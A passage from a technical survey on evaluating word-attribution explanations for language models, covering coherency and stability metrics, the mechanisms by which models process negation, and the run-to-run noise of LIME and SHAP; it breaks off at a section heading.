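For five words, the cosine is roughly $0.82+0.18\rho$, so a difference of 0.05 between two cosines corresponds to a fairly large difference in $\rho$, about 0.28.

The dependence on $n$ is a more serious problem. Suppose that pairs with matching predictions share three words each, and pairs with different predictions share six. Random rankings would then have average cosines of 0.857 and 0.808, giving a coherency score of 0.049 even though they contain no information about the model. Length and prediction could well be related in this way, for instance if a model predicts the same common word whenever the prompt contains little information.

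In the Mistral experiment, where pairs shared about four or five words, the bias from length could hardly have exceeded 0.015. For five words, the cosine of two random rankings has a standard deviation of 0.09. With 90 pairs in one group and 177 in the other, a random method's coherency scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.012. The bias could therefore be as large as ordinary chance variation.

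Spearman's correlation removes this bias because it averages zero for unrelated rankings of any length. Its standard deviation still depends on length. For $n$ words it is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.71 for three words and 0.33 for ten. Short prompts are therefore still poor evidence, whichever measure one uses.

Cosine similarity and Spearman's correlation also differ in how they handle ties. Suppose the sentiment example has four more words with no effect, and the scores are exact Shapley values. In the affirmative phrase, "good" ranks first and the four other words tie, with an average rank of 3.5. In the negated phrase, once "not" is dropped from the list, all five words score zero and share rank 3. The cosine between these lists is 0.95, although the rating has reversed and the second list doesn't distinguish between the words. Spearman's correlation is undefined here, which is inconvenient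 but alerts the researcher that there is no ranking to compare.

### An explainer that knows only the predicted token

A high coherency score does not show that a method reveals anything about how the words contributed. For example, an "explainer" could draw one random ranking for each token and return it whenever that token is the model's top token. Every prompt that leads to "super" would then get the same ranking, whatever the prompt contains.

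When two prompts lead to the same token, this empty explainer ranks their shared words identically, and the cosine is 1. When they lead to different tokens, it uses two unrelated rankings, and the expected cosine is $c_n$. Its coherency score is therefore, on average,

$$1-c_n=\frac{n-1}{2(2n+1)}$$

which is 0.18 for five words. The highest score that any method could reach is 0.36, which would require opposite rankings in every pair with different predictions. A faithful method would probably do worse than the empty one, because real models sometimes reach the same token in different ways.

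No serious method works like this. But for every method in the experiment, the target changes when the top token changes, and the coherency score counts any resulting shift as a success.

The score is much better at excluding pure noise. Random rankings have an expected cosine of $c_n$ in both groups, as long as the lengths are the same, so they score zero on average. A method that always gives the same ranking has a cosine of 1 in both groups and also scores zero. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore has the advantage of giving neither method credit. Researchers should still report the two averages separately, since a score of zero could come from either random or constant rankings.

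Noise can produce a positive coherency score if it is stronger in one group than in the other. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, treat each feature's score as a distribution over repeated runs and ask how much neighbouring distributions overlap. For two bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a gap of $\Delta$ between their means, their measure of separation is

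$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. It runs from 0, for complete overlap, towards 1. If the gap equals one standard deviation, $d$ is about 0.55, and a single run puts the two words in the wrong order about 24% of the time. Conti and colleagues call a ranking $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that all stay separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold.

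The gaps between the words' scores may well differ across the two groups of a coherency test. Suppose a method ignores the negation completely, and its rankings on repeated runs correlate at 0.9 for the pairs with matching predictions but only 0.6 for the others. With five shared words, it would get a coherency score of about 0.055, entirely from noise. Running the method twice on every prompt would reveal this noise.

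### Stability and consistency

Other researchers have put similar requirements into formulas. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation anywhere within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\Phi(f,x)$ is its explanation at input $x$. Lower values are better, and the formula does not include the model's prediction. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation is optimal by this measure but useless, and that a good explanation may be sensitive because the model is. The measure also suits images better than text, because a pixel's brightness can change by a small amount, while "not" is either inserted or left out.

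Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, come closer to coherency. They consider only nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted label, and divide the change in the explanation by a change in the model. One of their three versions uses the model's internal representation $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\mathrm{RRS}=\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}_x,\;\hat y_{x'}=\hat y_x}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{\mathcal{L}_x-\mathcal{L}_{x'}}{\mathcal{L}_x}\right\|_p,\;\epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

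Here $e_x$ and $e_{x'}$ are the explanations, $\mathcal{N}_x$ is the neighbourhood of $x$, and the small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Relative input stability has the same form but divides by the relative change in the input, while relative output stability divides by the change in the logits. For all three measures, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

Dividing by the change inside the model directly addresses the problem of the ingredient lists. Agarwal and colleagues note that a model may use "different logic paths" to predict the same label, and argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour does. In a small network they trained, some slightly altered inputs kept their predicted class even though their internal representations looked more like those of the other class. If "almonds" and "walnuts" activate different parts of a network,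 their attributions can differ under relative representation stability but not under coherency.

The logit version would also help with predictions that weaken without changing. But a large internal change may be unrelated to the prediction, and it would then let a noisy method pass. The division by $e_x$ fails when a word's score is zero, as with "good" in "not good". The formula also covers only matching predictions, so it does not require an explanation to change when the prediction does.

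Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, reverse the implication. Their measure of consistency asks whether inputs with the same explanation also have the same prediction. For an input $x$ with explanation $\pi$,

$$m^c(x)=\Pr_{x'\in_\mu C_\pi}\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\bigr),\qquad C_\pi=\{x':e(x')=\pi\}$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs that occur in practice. The overall score is the average over all inputs. This allows the same prediction to have many explanations, so the ingredient lists are no problem. It forbids different predictions from sharing an explanation, which is the demand that relative stability leaves out. (If an explanation names its words, "France" and "Italy" count as different explanations, and the example of the capitals passes too.)

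Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP, the standard implementation of Shapley values, is perfectly consistent and that LIME is not. SHAP's scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so identical scores imply identical outputs. This proof does not carry over to next-token prediction when the target is the probability of the most probable token. If that token is "Paris" for one prompt and "Rome" for another, both with a probability of 0.8, and the words in the two prompts get the same scores, you can recover the probability from the total but not the city. Converting the scores to ranks loses the total as well. When Dasgupta and colleagues did this on six datasets, the estimated consistency ranged from 0.02 to 0.56.

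Those low values partly reflect how rarely exact explanations recur, since an explanation that appears only once adds nothing to Dasgupta and colleagues' estimate. They show that if no explanation ever recurs, no amount of data can distinguish a perfectly consistent explainer from one that scores 0.5. Five words can be ranked in 120 ways and ten words in more than 3.6 million, so exact matches quickly become rare as texts get longer. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest treating explanations as equal if they are close enough, which again raises the question of how to measure similarity.

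Applying all four measures to three worthless explainers shows what each can rule out:

| Measure | Same scores for every input | New random ranking each time | One ranking per predicted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 0, the best value | Poor | 0 unless a nearby input has another prediction |
| Relative stability | 0, the best value | Poor | 0, the best value |
| Consistency | The rate at which inputs share a prediction | About the same rate | 1, the best value, if no two tokens share a ranking |
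| Coherency score | 0 | 0 on average | 0.18 on average for five words |

Of the four, only coherency gives constant scores no credit without needing exact repetitions. But none of them reliably detects the explainer that uses only the predicted token, because none checks what the scores imply about individual words.

### Checking the scores against the model

To check those claims, one has to change the input and see what the model does. Yeh and colleagues pair sensitivity with a measure of this kind, called infidelity:

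$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\left[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\right]$$

$I$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. The first term is the effect that the scores predict, and the second is the effect on the model. The empty explainer would almost certainly do badly here. If an explanation is much more sensitive than the model around some input, its infidelity must be large somewhere nearby.

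Negation is still a problem for infidelity. Suppose that $I$ removes "not", "good" or both from "not good", each with equal probability. The lowest possible infidelity is then 4/9, from scores of −1/3 for "good" and −4/3 for "not". Shapley values have an infidelity of 2/3, and leave-one-out has 4/3. The ranking of these methods changes with another choice of removals. For example, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 if $I$ never removes both words.

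Ju and colleagues found the same dependence in practice. They compared leave-one-out with two other attribution methods, Marg and HEDGE, on a sentiment classifier. They could make any of the three rank first by changing only how the test altered the important or unimportant words (deleting them, replacing them or padding them out). Each method did best when the test resembled its own procedure. They conclude that such tests use one attribution method to judge another. Coherency avoids this particular problem because it compares attributions only with each other and with the predictions.

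*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a way to narrow the choice. It calls an attribution faithful, relative to a set of interventions, if the scores predict their effects within a stated tolerance and if training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Few ordinary language models are trained on sentences with arbitrary gaps, so most masking tests would fail the second condition.

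A negation pair comes much closer to meeting this condition. Removing "not" from "A mom is not a" leaves "A mom is a", which is ordinary English and already part of the data. If the target is fixed to one token, the difference between its probabilities after the two prompts is the effect of "not" in that sentence, and no masking is needed. A researcher could compare this difference with the score that an explanation method gives "not". The comparison would favour leave-one-out. Shapley values would not match the difference, but legitimately so, because they divide the effect of interactions among the words. Still, the comparison would expose a method that gave "not" an arbitrary score, which the coherency test cannot do.

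## What language models do when a sentence is negated

An attribution should change after a negation only if the model responds to the negation. Language models often give the same answer with and without "not", but their logits and internal activity suggest that the negation usually does affect the calculation, though not always enough to change the answer.

### How often the answer stays the same

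Models older than those in the coherency experiment also had trouble with negation. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) compared how models filled in a missing word in statements with and without a negation. BERT-large, an early model trained to fill such gaps, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and the negation raised its probability for "fly" from about 0.61 to 0.74. It did better with "Lexus is owned by", where adding "not" changed its answer from "Toyota" to "Ferrari".

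BERT-large's apparent sensitivity to negation depended on the measure. For statements about birthplaces, negation changed the model's top word in 80% of pairs, but its overall ranking of the candidate words changed little, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between the rankings before and after.

Current models still make this mistake. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" with negated versions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any other city would be a good answer. The 105,048 pairs come from six benchmarks covering facts, logical reasoning and images, and use "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" as the negation. They are the pairs that remained after an AI judge rejected 17% of the original set, mostly because "never" added a meaning about time.

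The researchers tested eight models on about half of these pairs and looked at the cases in which a model had answered the original question correctly. In 37% to 71% of them, the model gave the same answer to the negated question:

| Model | Repeated the original answer | Correct on the original question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 44.8% |
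| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 39.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 54.3% |

Larger Gemma models were less likely to give the same answer after a sentence was negated, but the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better than the largest Gemma. When models changed their answers, the new answer was of the right type (for example, one city replaced by another) in 87% to 98% of cases.

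Some of this repetition may occur because models treat "not" as a mistake, rather than overlook it, and answer the more usual question. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all eight models repeated themselves more often than average on the one benchmark of the six that uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". These prompts are also the closest to those in the coherency experiment.

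Across the six open models, the higher the probability of the original answer, the less often the answer changed when the question was negated, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. Models also tended to give particular answers to negated questions. When the answer Gemma 3 12B gave most often was the one it needed to avoid, it changed its answer in only 34% of cases, compared with 53% otherwise.

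Failures also occur when there is no fact to recall. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas, worded as "They should" or "They should not" do something. Disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing the action. Four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time with the affirmative wording and 77% with the negated one. If they had ignored "not" completely, they would have agreed with 24% of the negated proposals too, and their disagreement with the other 76% would have counted as endorsement, close to the 77% observed.

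That match does not prove that the models ignored the word. The figures are averages over four models. Elkins and Chun also had people read a sample of the responses and found that the measure overcounted real endorsement by 38%. Most commercial models were more stable, and a version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was 57% less sensitive to the wording than the version that does not.

Language models respond to the wording of a negation as well as its meaning. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content depending on whether it was negated with a prefix or with the word "not". Results from one form of negation may therefore not apply to another.

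### Logits that move the right way

Answers are a crude measure because a model can respond to "not" without changing its answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the response to "not" from the change in answer, using 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The word "indeed" keeps the affirmative prompt about as long as the negated one. Each pair has a suitable answer for the affirmative prompt, $y_+$ ("frog"), and one for the negated prompt, $y_-$ ("dog").

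The researchers compared the logits of these two answers. If $\ell_P(t)$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $P$, the preference for "dog" over "frog" is

$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(y_-) - \ell_P(y_+)$$

Negative accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the right answer after the negated prompt $P_-$ ($\Delta(P_-) > 0$). Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which negating the affirmative prompt $P_+$ moves the preference in the right direction ($\Delta(P_-) > \Delta(P_+)$).

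Suppose the logits of "frog" and "dog" are 12 and 8 after the affirmative prompt, and 10 and 9 after the negated one. Then $\Delta$ rises from −4 to −1. The model still ranks "frog" higher, so the pair fails on accuracy, but it passes on sensitivity. "Frog" is about 55 times as likely as "dog" before the negation, and less than 3 times as likely after it.

This pattern was common in all six models that Zhou and colleagues tested:

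| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The Mistral figures are the most relevant here because the coherency experiment used a Mistral 7B model. Mistral preferred the wrong answer in 54.8% of negated prompts, but its logits failed to move the right way in only 4.9% of pairs. So in at least 49.9% of all pairs, or more than nine out of ten of the wrong preferences, the logits moved the right way but the model still preferred the wrong answer.

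Negative accuracy compares two preset answers, so 45.2% is not the share of prompts in which Mistral's top token was correct. Both metrics also depend on which answers are used. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers, Mistral's negative accuracy rose to 52.8% and its sensitivity to 97.8%. Sensitivity counts any movement in the right direction as a success, so it shows that models respond to negation but not how strongly. The average movement was almost never as large with randomly chosen answer tokens as with the real ones, so the movement with the real ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

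### Attention heads that favour the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues switched off parts of the models to find out why the response so often falls short. Each model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, and Mistral has 32. In each layer, attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the information at each token's position. The prediction comes from the last position.

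The researchers suspected that some attention heads in later layers promote words associated with the prompt, such as "frog" after "amphibian", even when the prompt contains "not". They call these shortcut attention heads. To disable a head, they let it attend only to the current token and to the first token, a marker that carries no useful information. The intervention is fairly mild because 78% of the attention from the last position in Mistral already goes to those two tokens.

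Disabling all of Mistral's attention from layer 18 onwards raised its negative accuracy from 45.2% to 65.9%. The other five models improved by between 8 and 17 percentage points, and positive accuracy barely changed. Removing part of a model rarely makes it better at a task, so this is good evidence that the later layers had been counteracting the negation. The figures slightly overstate the benefit, though, because the researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result. Mistral still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut heads account for only some of its failures.

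Other researchers also found that a few heads have most of the influence. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that most of the more than 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B did not affect whether the model produced a forbidden word, while a few raised or lowered the word's logit by up to 4. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of negation in the small model GPT-2 mainly to heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads shifted the model's preference one way on the researchers' own sentences and slightly the other way on an outside dataset, so a head's role may depend on the kind of sentence.

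### How "not" reaches the prediction

A model could arrive at "dog" in two ways. It could favour animals in general and then lower the logits of amphibians, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that directly favours other animals, which they call construction. They found evidence of both in Mistral and Llama 3.1.

In the early layers, information about "not" moves to the position of the negated word, such as "amphibian". By layer 4 of Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could tell from that position alone, almost without error, whether the prompt was negated. Attention heads in the middle layers, around layer 14, then carry the result to the last position. The researchers checked which words the output of these heads would promote or demote if it went straight to the prediction. It promoted "solid" for "not a gas" and "inland"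 for places not near the ocean.

An AI annotator found words related to the negated phrase among the most promoted words in over 80% of the prompts, and words related to the original concept among the most demoted in over 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that constructing the negated meaning plays a larger part than suppressing the original concept. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because a prompt counted if one suitable word appeared in any of nine layers, and far more words fit "not an amphibian" than "amphibian".

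Yoon and colleagues traced the route with activation patching. This means running a model on both prompts, replacing one piece of its internal activity with the matching piece from the other run, and measuring the effect. For the original answer $a$ ("Madrid") and the alternative $b$ ("Paris"), they define the gap $g = \log P(b) - \log P(a)$. The effect of a replacement in the negated prompt is then

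$$\frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{patched}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}}$$

which is 0% if nothing changes and 100% if the model's preference returns to what it was without the negation.

In Gemma 3 12B, they patched the attention between groups of tokens, four layers at a time. These were the largest effects:

| Path | Largest effect | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| From the negation directly to the last position | 1.3% | not given |
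| From the negation to words like "the capital of" | 15.1% | 8–11 |
| From words like "the capital of" to the last position | 21.9% | 22–25 |
| From words like "Spain" to the last position | 15.6% | 28–31 |

The negation therefore affects the prediction mainly through other words. Yoon and colleagues point out that each figure comes from a separate intervention, so the figures together don't fully describe how this happens. They also analysed only pairs in which the model had found a suitable alternative.

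Negation shifts the model's internal state at the last position in much the same direction whatever the question. When the researchers subtracted this common shift at layer 24, Gemma 3 12B returned to its original answer in 41.8% of cases, compared with 4.6% without the intervention. But the intervention had little effect on Qwen3.5 and none on Llama 3.1 at the layer tested, so the findings about Gemma may not apply fully to other models.

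After this shift, some attention heads in Gemma attend less to "Spain", which weakens the recall of "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. Some MLP neurons also promote particular cities, such as "Paris", largely regardless of which city the question rules out.

### Two explanations of the same failures

Both teams found that when a model gives the same answer after a sentence is negated, it has usually still responded to the negation. In Gemma 3 12B, one head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model succeeded, but only from 38% to 17% when it failed. The two accounts describe a similar route, in which information about "not" first moves to a nearby phrase and then reaches the last position in the middle layers.

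Researchers disagree about the cause of the failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a competing mechanism, the shortcut heads, which overrides otherwise sound processing of negation. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to the processing itself, because the model makes the original answer less likely and a favoured answer more likely, but doesn't use its knowledge of the original answer to decide what to exclude. If the reduction is too small, or the favoured answer is the original one, the model gives the same answer again.

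The difference may come partly from the prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian" names the concept to avoid, and the model can build a representation of its opposite. "What is not the capital of Spain?" doesn't contain "Madrid", so the model has to recall the answer it should avoid, and suppressing that recall is a natural way to answer correctly. The models also differed. Zhou and colleagues studied base models, which have had no training as assistants, whereas the open models in the other study had been trained to follow instructions.

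The two explanations may also overlap, since a head that still recalls "Madrid" too strongly could count as a shortcut or as weak suppression. Neither explanation covers most of the failures on its own. Disabling late attention removed a net 38% of Mistral's wrong preferences. When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the changes they had identified in Gemma 3 12B, 42% of its repeated answers changed. They also expected failures to involve stronger recall of the original answer, but they found no such difference in the relevant heads' support for it in any of the four models tested.

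Their training method gives further evidence that models respond in a useful direction. It takes the change in logits that the negation already causes and multiplies it:

$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{original}} + \beta\,(\ell_{\text{negated}} - \ell_{\text{original}})$$

The factor $\beta$ starts at 1 and increases until another token leads the original top token by as much as the original top token first led the runner-up. In the example with "frog" and "dog", if these are the two leading tokens, $\Delta$ becomes $-4 + 3\beta$ and has to reach 4, so $\beta$ is about 2.7. The researchers then trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the six benchmarks to produce these exaggerated logits. On the other five, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, and nearly all the new answers were of the right type. The method never specifies which alternative to choose, so the model's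 response to "not" must already have contained much of the information needed to choose one.

### Consequences for coherency tests

Neither team scored the words of the prompts, so any consequences for attributions are inferred. The main inference is that a model may often respond to the negation even when its top token is the same for both prompts in a pair. A coherency test would then wrongly expect the two prompts to have similar attributions.

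Different top tokens can also mislead, because a tiny change in the logits can swap two tokens that are almost tied. This may have happened in many of the birthplace statements, where BERT-large usually changed its top word but kept most of its ranking. Sorting pairs by top token can therefore miss some changes and overstate others, so a graded measure of how much the prediction changed would suit these models better.

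Sorting the pairs by whether their predictions match may also introduce a bias. A model repeats its answer more often when it is confident, so the matching pairs probably contain more confident predictions than the other pairs. If an attribution method is less noisy when the model is confident, this difference alone could give the method a positive coherency score. A researcher could check for this by comparing pairs with similar confidence.

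Mistral's logits usually change when "not" is added, even when the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability. The negation word's high score was therefore probably faithful in at least some of the 22 senseless completions where SyntaxShap ranked it highly.

Methods that judge a word by the attention it gets from the last position are likely to miss much of the effect of negation. In Gemma 3 12B, the direct path from "not" to the last position had almost no effect. The negation reached that position through phrases like "the capital of", so such a method could attribute the effect of "not" to those phrases. Leave-one-out and Shapley values avoid this problem in principle, because removing "not" from the input also removes its influence on the other words. Amara and colleagues hid words by setting the attention on them to zero, which would have had the same effect only if they did so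 at every position and in every layer.

The shared words are harder to judge. Negating a concept does not erase it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept a model had been told to suppress was still recoverable from its internal state, somewhat less than after a plain mention but far more than if the prompt had never contained it. "Amphibian" may therefore contribute a good deal to both predictions, "frog" and "dog". For questions like the one about Spain, however, the results for Gemma suggest that after a successful negation "Spain" should matter less and "the capital of" should matter more. Although the predictions change in both kinds of prompt, a faithful attribution might change greatly only at "not" in the first kind and across several words in the second.

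## How far attributions move when an edit keeps the meaning

An attribution may change after a negation for reasons unrelated to meaning. Some methods give different scores when run twice on the same sentence, and most do after a synonym swap that leaves the prediction unchanged. Some of the change after a swap can be correct, though, because new wording can change how a model reaches the same answer. Nearly all the measurements come from classifiers, such as models that label reviews as positive or negative, so they are only a rough guide to next-token prediction.

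### Different scores for the same text

LIME draws different random copies of the text on each run. Words interact, and a linear model can't reproduce an interaction exactly, so how LIME spreads the error over the words depends on which copies it draws. The differences between runs would hardly matter if the target were a sum of separate word effects, because any large enough set of copies would then lead to the same fit.

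Sampled Shapley values vary for a similar reason, because they depend on which word orders the sampler draws. In the earlier model of "not good", the word "not" changes the rating by either 0 or −2, depending on the order, so a single random order never gives its true score of −1. The average over $m$ orders has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.2 for 25 orders and 0.1 for 100. "Good" on its own always scores 1.

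Sampling noise is therefore largest for words whose effect depends on other words, such as negations. In a coherency test, pairs in which "not" changes the prediction probably involve stronger interactions than pairs in which it doesn't. Their attributions may be noisier as a result, which would inflate the coherency score.

The noise can be considerable. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on the same model and the same case from a tabular breast cancer dataset. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations. *BayLIME* (2020) reports that limiting the number of queries to the model, the best way to make LIME faster, also makes repeated runs disagree more.

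For text, Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. The average similarity was 71.5% for film reviews (about 230 tokens), 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms (29 tokens) and 82% for short sentences from a gender-bias dataset (11 tokens). These figures combine random variation with the effect of changing the number of copies. In a later experiment, Burger and colleagues kept the number fixed, which isolates the random variation. On unchanged film reviews, 82–83% of the five highest-ranked words stayed in the top five, so LIME replaced almost one of the five.

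*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) found much lower agreement between repeated runs. They ran each explanation method five times per document on three detectors' verdicts for 305 documents. LIME scored only 0.136 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement by chance. One likely reason is that they used at most 1,000 altered copies for documents of 50 to 150 words.

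Partition SHAP, a version of Shapley values with no random step, averaged 0.695 in the same test. Its repeated runs agreed perfectly on two of the three detectors, so its score on the third must have been about 0.09. That detector, DetectGPT, classifies a text using randomly altered versions of it, and Schoenegger and colleagues had cut the number of versions from 100 to 5 to save time. Repeated runs can therefore disagree because the model is random, even if the attribution method is not. This problem doesn't normally arise when explaining next-token probabilities, but it does when the target is chosen by random sampling.

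*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) measures how much explanations vary with the randomness of training, and reports that they are slightly less stable when the words in the training sentences are shuffled. This variation does not belong in the noise floor for a single fixed model, because retrained copies are different models and a faithful method may have to explain them differently.

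### Replacing a single token

Schoenegger and colleagues also tested a very small edit, in which T5, a small language model, replaced one randomly chosen token in each document with new text. They kept only versions to which the detector gave the same label, then compared the scores of the words that the versions had in common. Partition SHAP reached an alpha of 0.596 and LIME reached 0.394.

LIME's attributions thus appeared to match more closely across edited documents than across repeated runs on the same document. Editing a document can't make LIME less random, so the two figures are probably not on the same scale, perhaps because the comparison of edited documents left out some of the words. Subtracting one from the other to find the effect of the edit would be a mistake.

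Schoenegger and colleagues also point out that a detector may give two versions the same label for different reasons, so their test may make the methods look less stable than they are.

The correct attribution for an unedited word can change even when the model's probability doesn't. In the earlier ingredient-list example, replacing "walnuts" with "raisins" doubles the correct score of "almonds" while the model's output stays the same. A synonym swap could have the same effect if the model recognized only one of the two synonyms. The relative stability measures of Agarwal and colleagues are one way to allow for this.

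### Two criteria that rank methods differently

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, proposed a stricter test with up to four synonym swaps. Instead of choosing swaps at random, they search for those that disturb the attribution most:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; \rho\bigl(m(x), m(\tilde{x})\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |s_y(x) - s_y(\tilde{x})| \le \tau, \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_0 \le k$$

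Here $x$ is the original text, $\tilde{x}$ is the edited text, $m$ ranks the words by importance, and $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation. The conditions limit the change in the predicted label's probability $s_y$ to $\tau$ and the number of swaps to $k = 4$. The search starts with the most important word, tries its synonyms, keeps the one that changes the ranking most, and moves on to the next word. It stops after four swaps or when the probability has changed by more than $\tau$. The remaining correlation measures the method's stability, and higher is better.

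Their other criterion, sensitivity, tests whether the model depends on the words that an attribution ranks highest. It leaves every word in place and adds noise to the embeddings of the top-ranked words, $r_k$, until the prediction changes:

$$\epsilon_{r_k} = \min \|\delta_{r_k}\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(e(x) + \delta_{r_k}) \neq y$$

The embeddings are $e(x)$, the original prediction is $y$, and $\delta_{r_k}$ is the noise, whose size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Yin and colleagues approximate the smallest sufficient noise with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the direction that lowers the model's confidence without going beyond a set distance. A binary search then finds the shortest distance that works. They repeat this for the top 10% to 50% of the words and combine the results. A low value is good, because it means that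 a little noise on these words was enough. (This is unrelated to the maximum sensitivity of Yeh and colleagues, which measures how much an explanation changes.)

The main reason to add noise rather than delete words is that deletion breaks the text and destroys interactions between words. Yin and colleagues give an example in which "not" and "hold" together make a sentence negative. The usual removal test ranks "hold" below "will" in importance, whereas sensitivity rates both "not" and "hold" as important.

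They compared the methods on 200 texts from each of three datasets, using BERT and an older type of network called a BiLSTM. These are some of the results for BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews:

| Method | Drop in probability after removing top words (higher is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.202 | 0.853 | −0.343 |
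| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.458 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.498 | 0.655 | 0.604 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.729 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.850 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.853 |

LIME did best on the removal test but was one of the less stable methods. On the other two datasets it again did best on removal and was the least stable, with a stability of only 0.002 on Yelp reviews. VaPGD, which Yin and colleagues designed, came first on both new criteria. It takes PGD steps from the original text and scores each word by how far its embedding moves, so it leads on sensitivity partly because it resembles the sensitivity test. Ju and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in removal tests.

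With the BiLSTM on Yelp, VaPGD had a stability of 0.901, but removing the words it ranked highest lowered the probability by only 0.166, compared with 0.780 for Integrated Gradients. A method can be stable because it responds weakly to what matters in a particular text, so stability alone does not make its explanations good.

LIME's low stability is also hard to interpret because some of it is probably noise from the random seed. Yin and colleagues used between 100 and 800 copies per explanation, and Yelp reviews average 120 tokens. Burger and colleagues found that with fewer than 4,000 copies, even a small change in the number of copies could change the explanation of a film review a lot.

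The search makes this noise look worse. Random scores should have an average correlation of zero, but here their correlation was −0.343. The search tried many swaps and kept the most disruptive result, which for random scores is just the worst of many chance draws. LIME's randomness can lower its correlation in the same way, whereas gradient methods give the same scores every time for a given text.

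Some of the swaps also changed the meaning. In the printed examples, "billion" becomes "trillion", "general motors" becomes "comprehensive motors", and "a film well worth seeing" becomes "a films well worth staring". In two of the BERT examples, the probability changes by 0.12 and 0.15, above the stated limit of 0.1. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability may come from the model or from the attribution method, and that separating the two would take further analysis. Still, a low score shows that a few swaps can rearrange an attribution while barely changing the probability.

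### An attack that includes a noise floor

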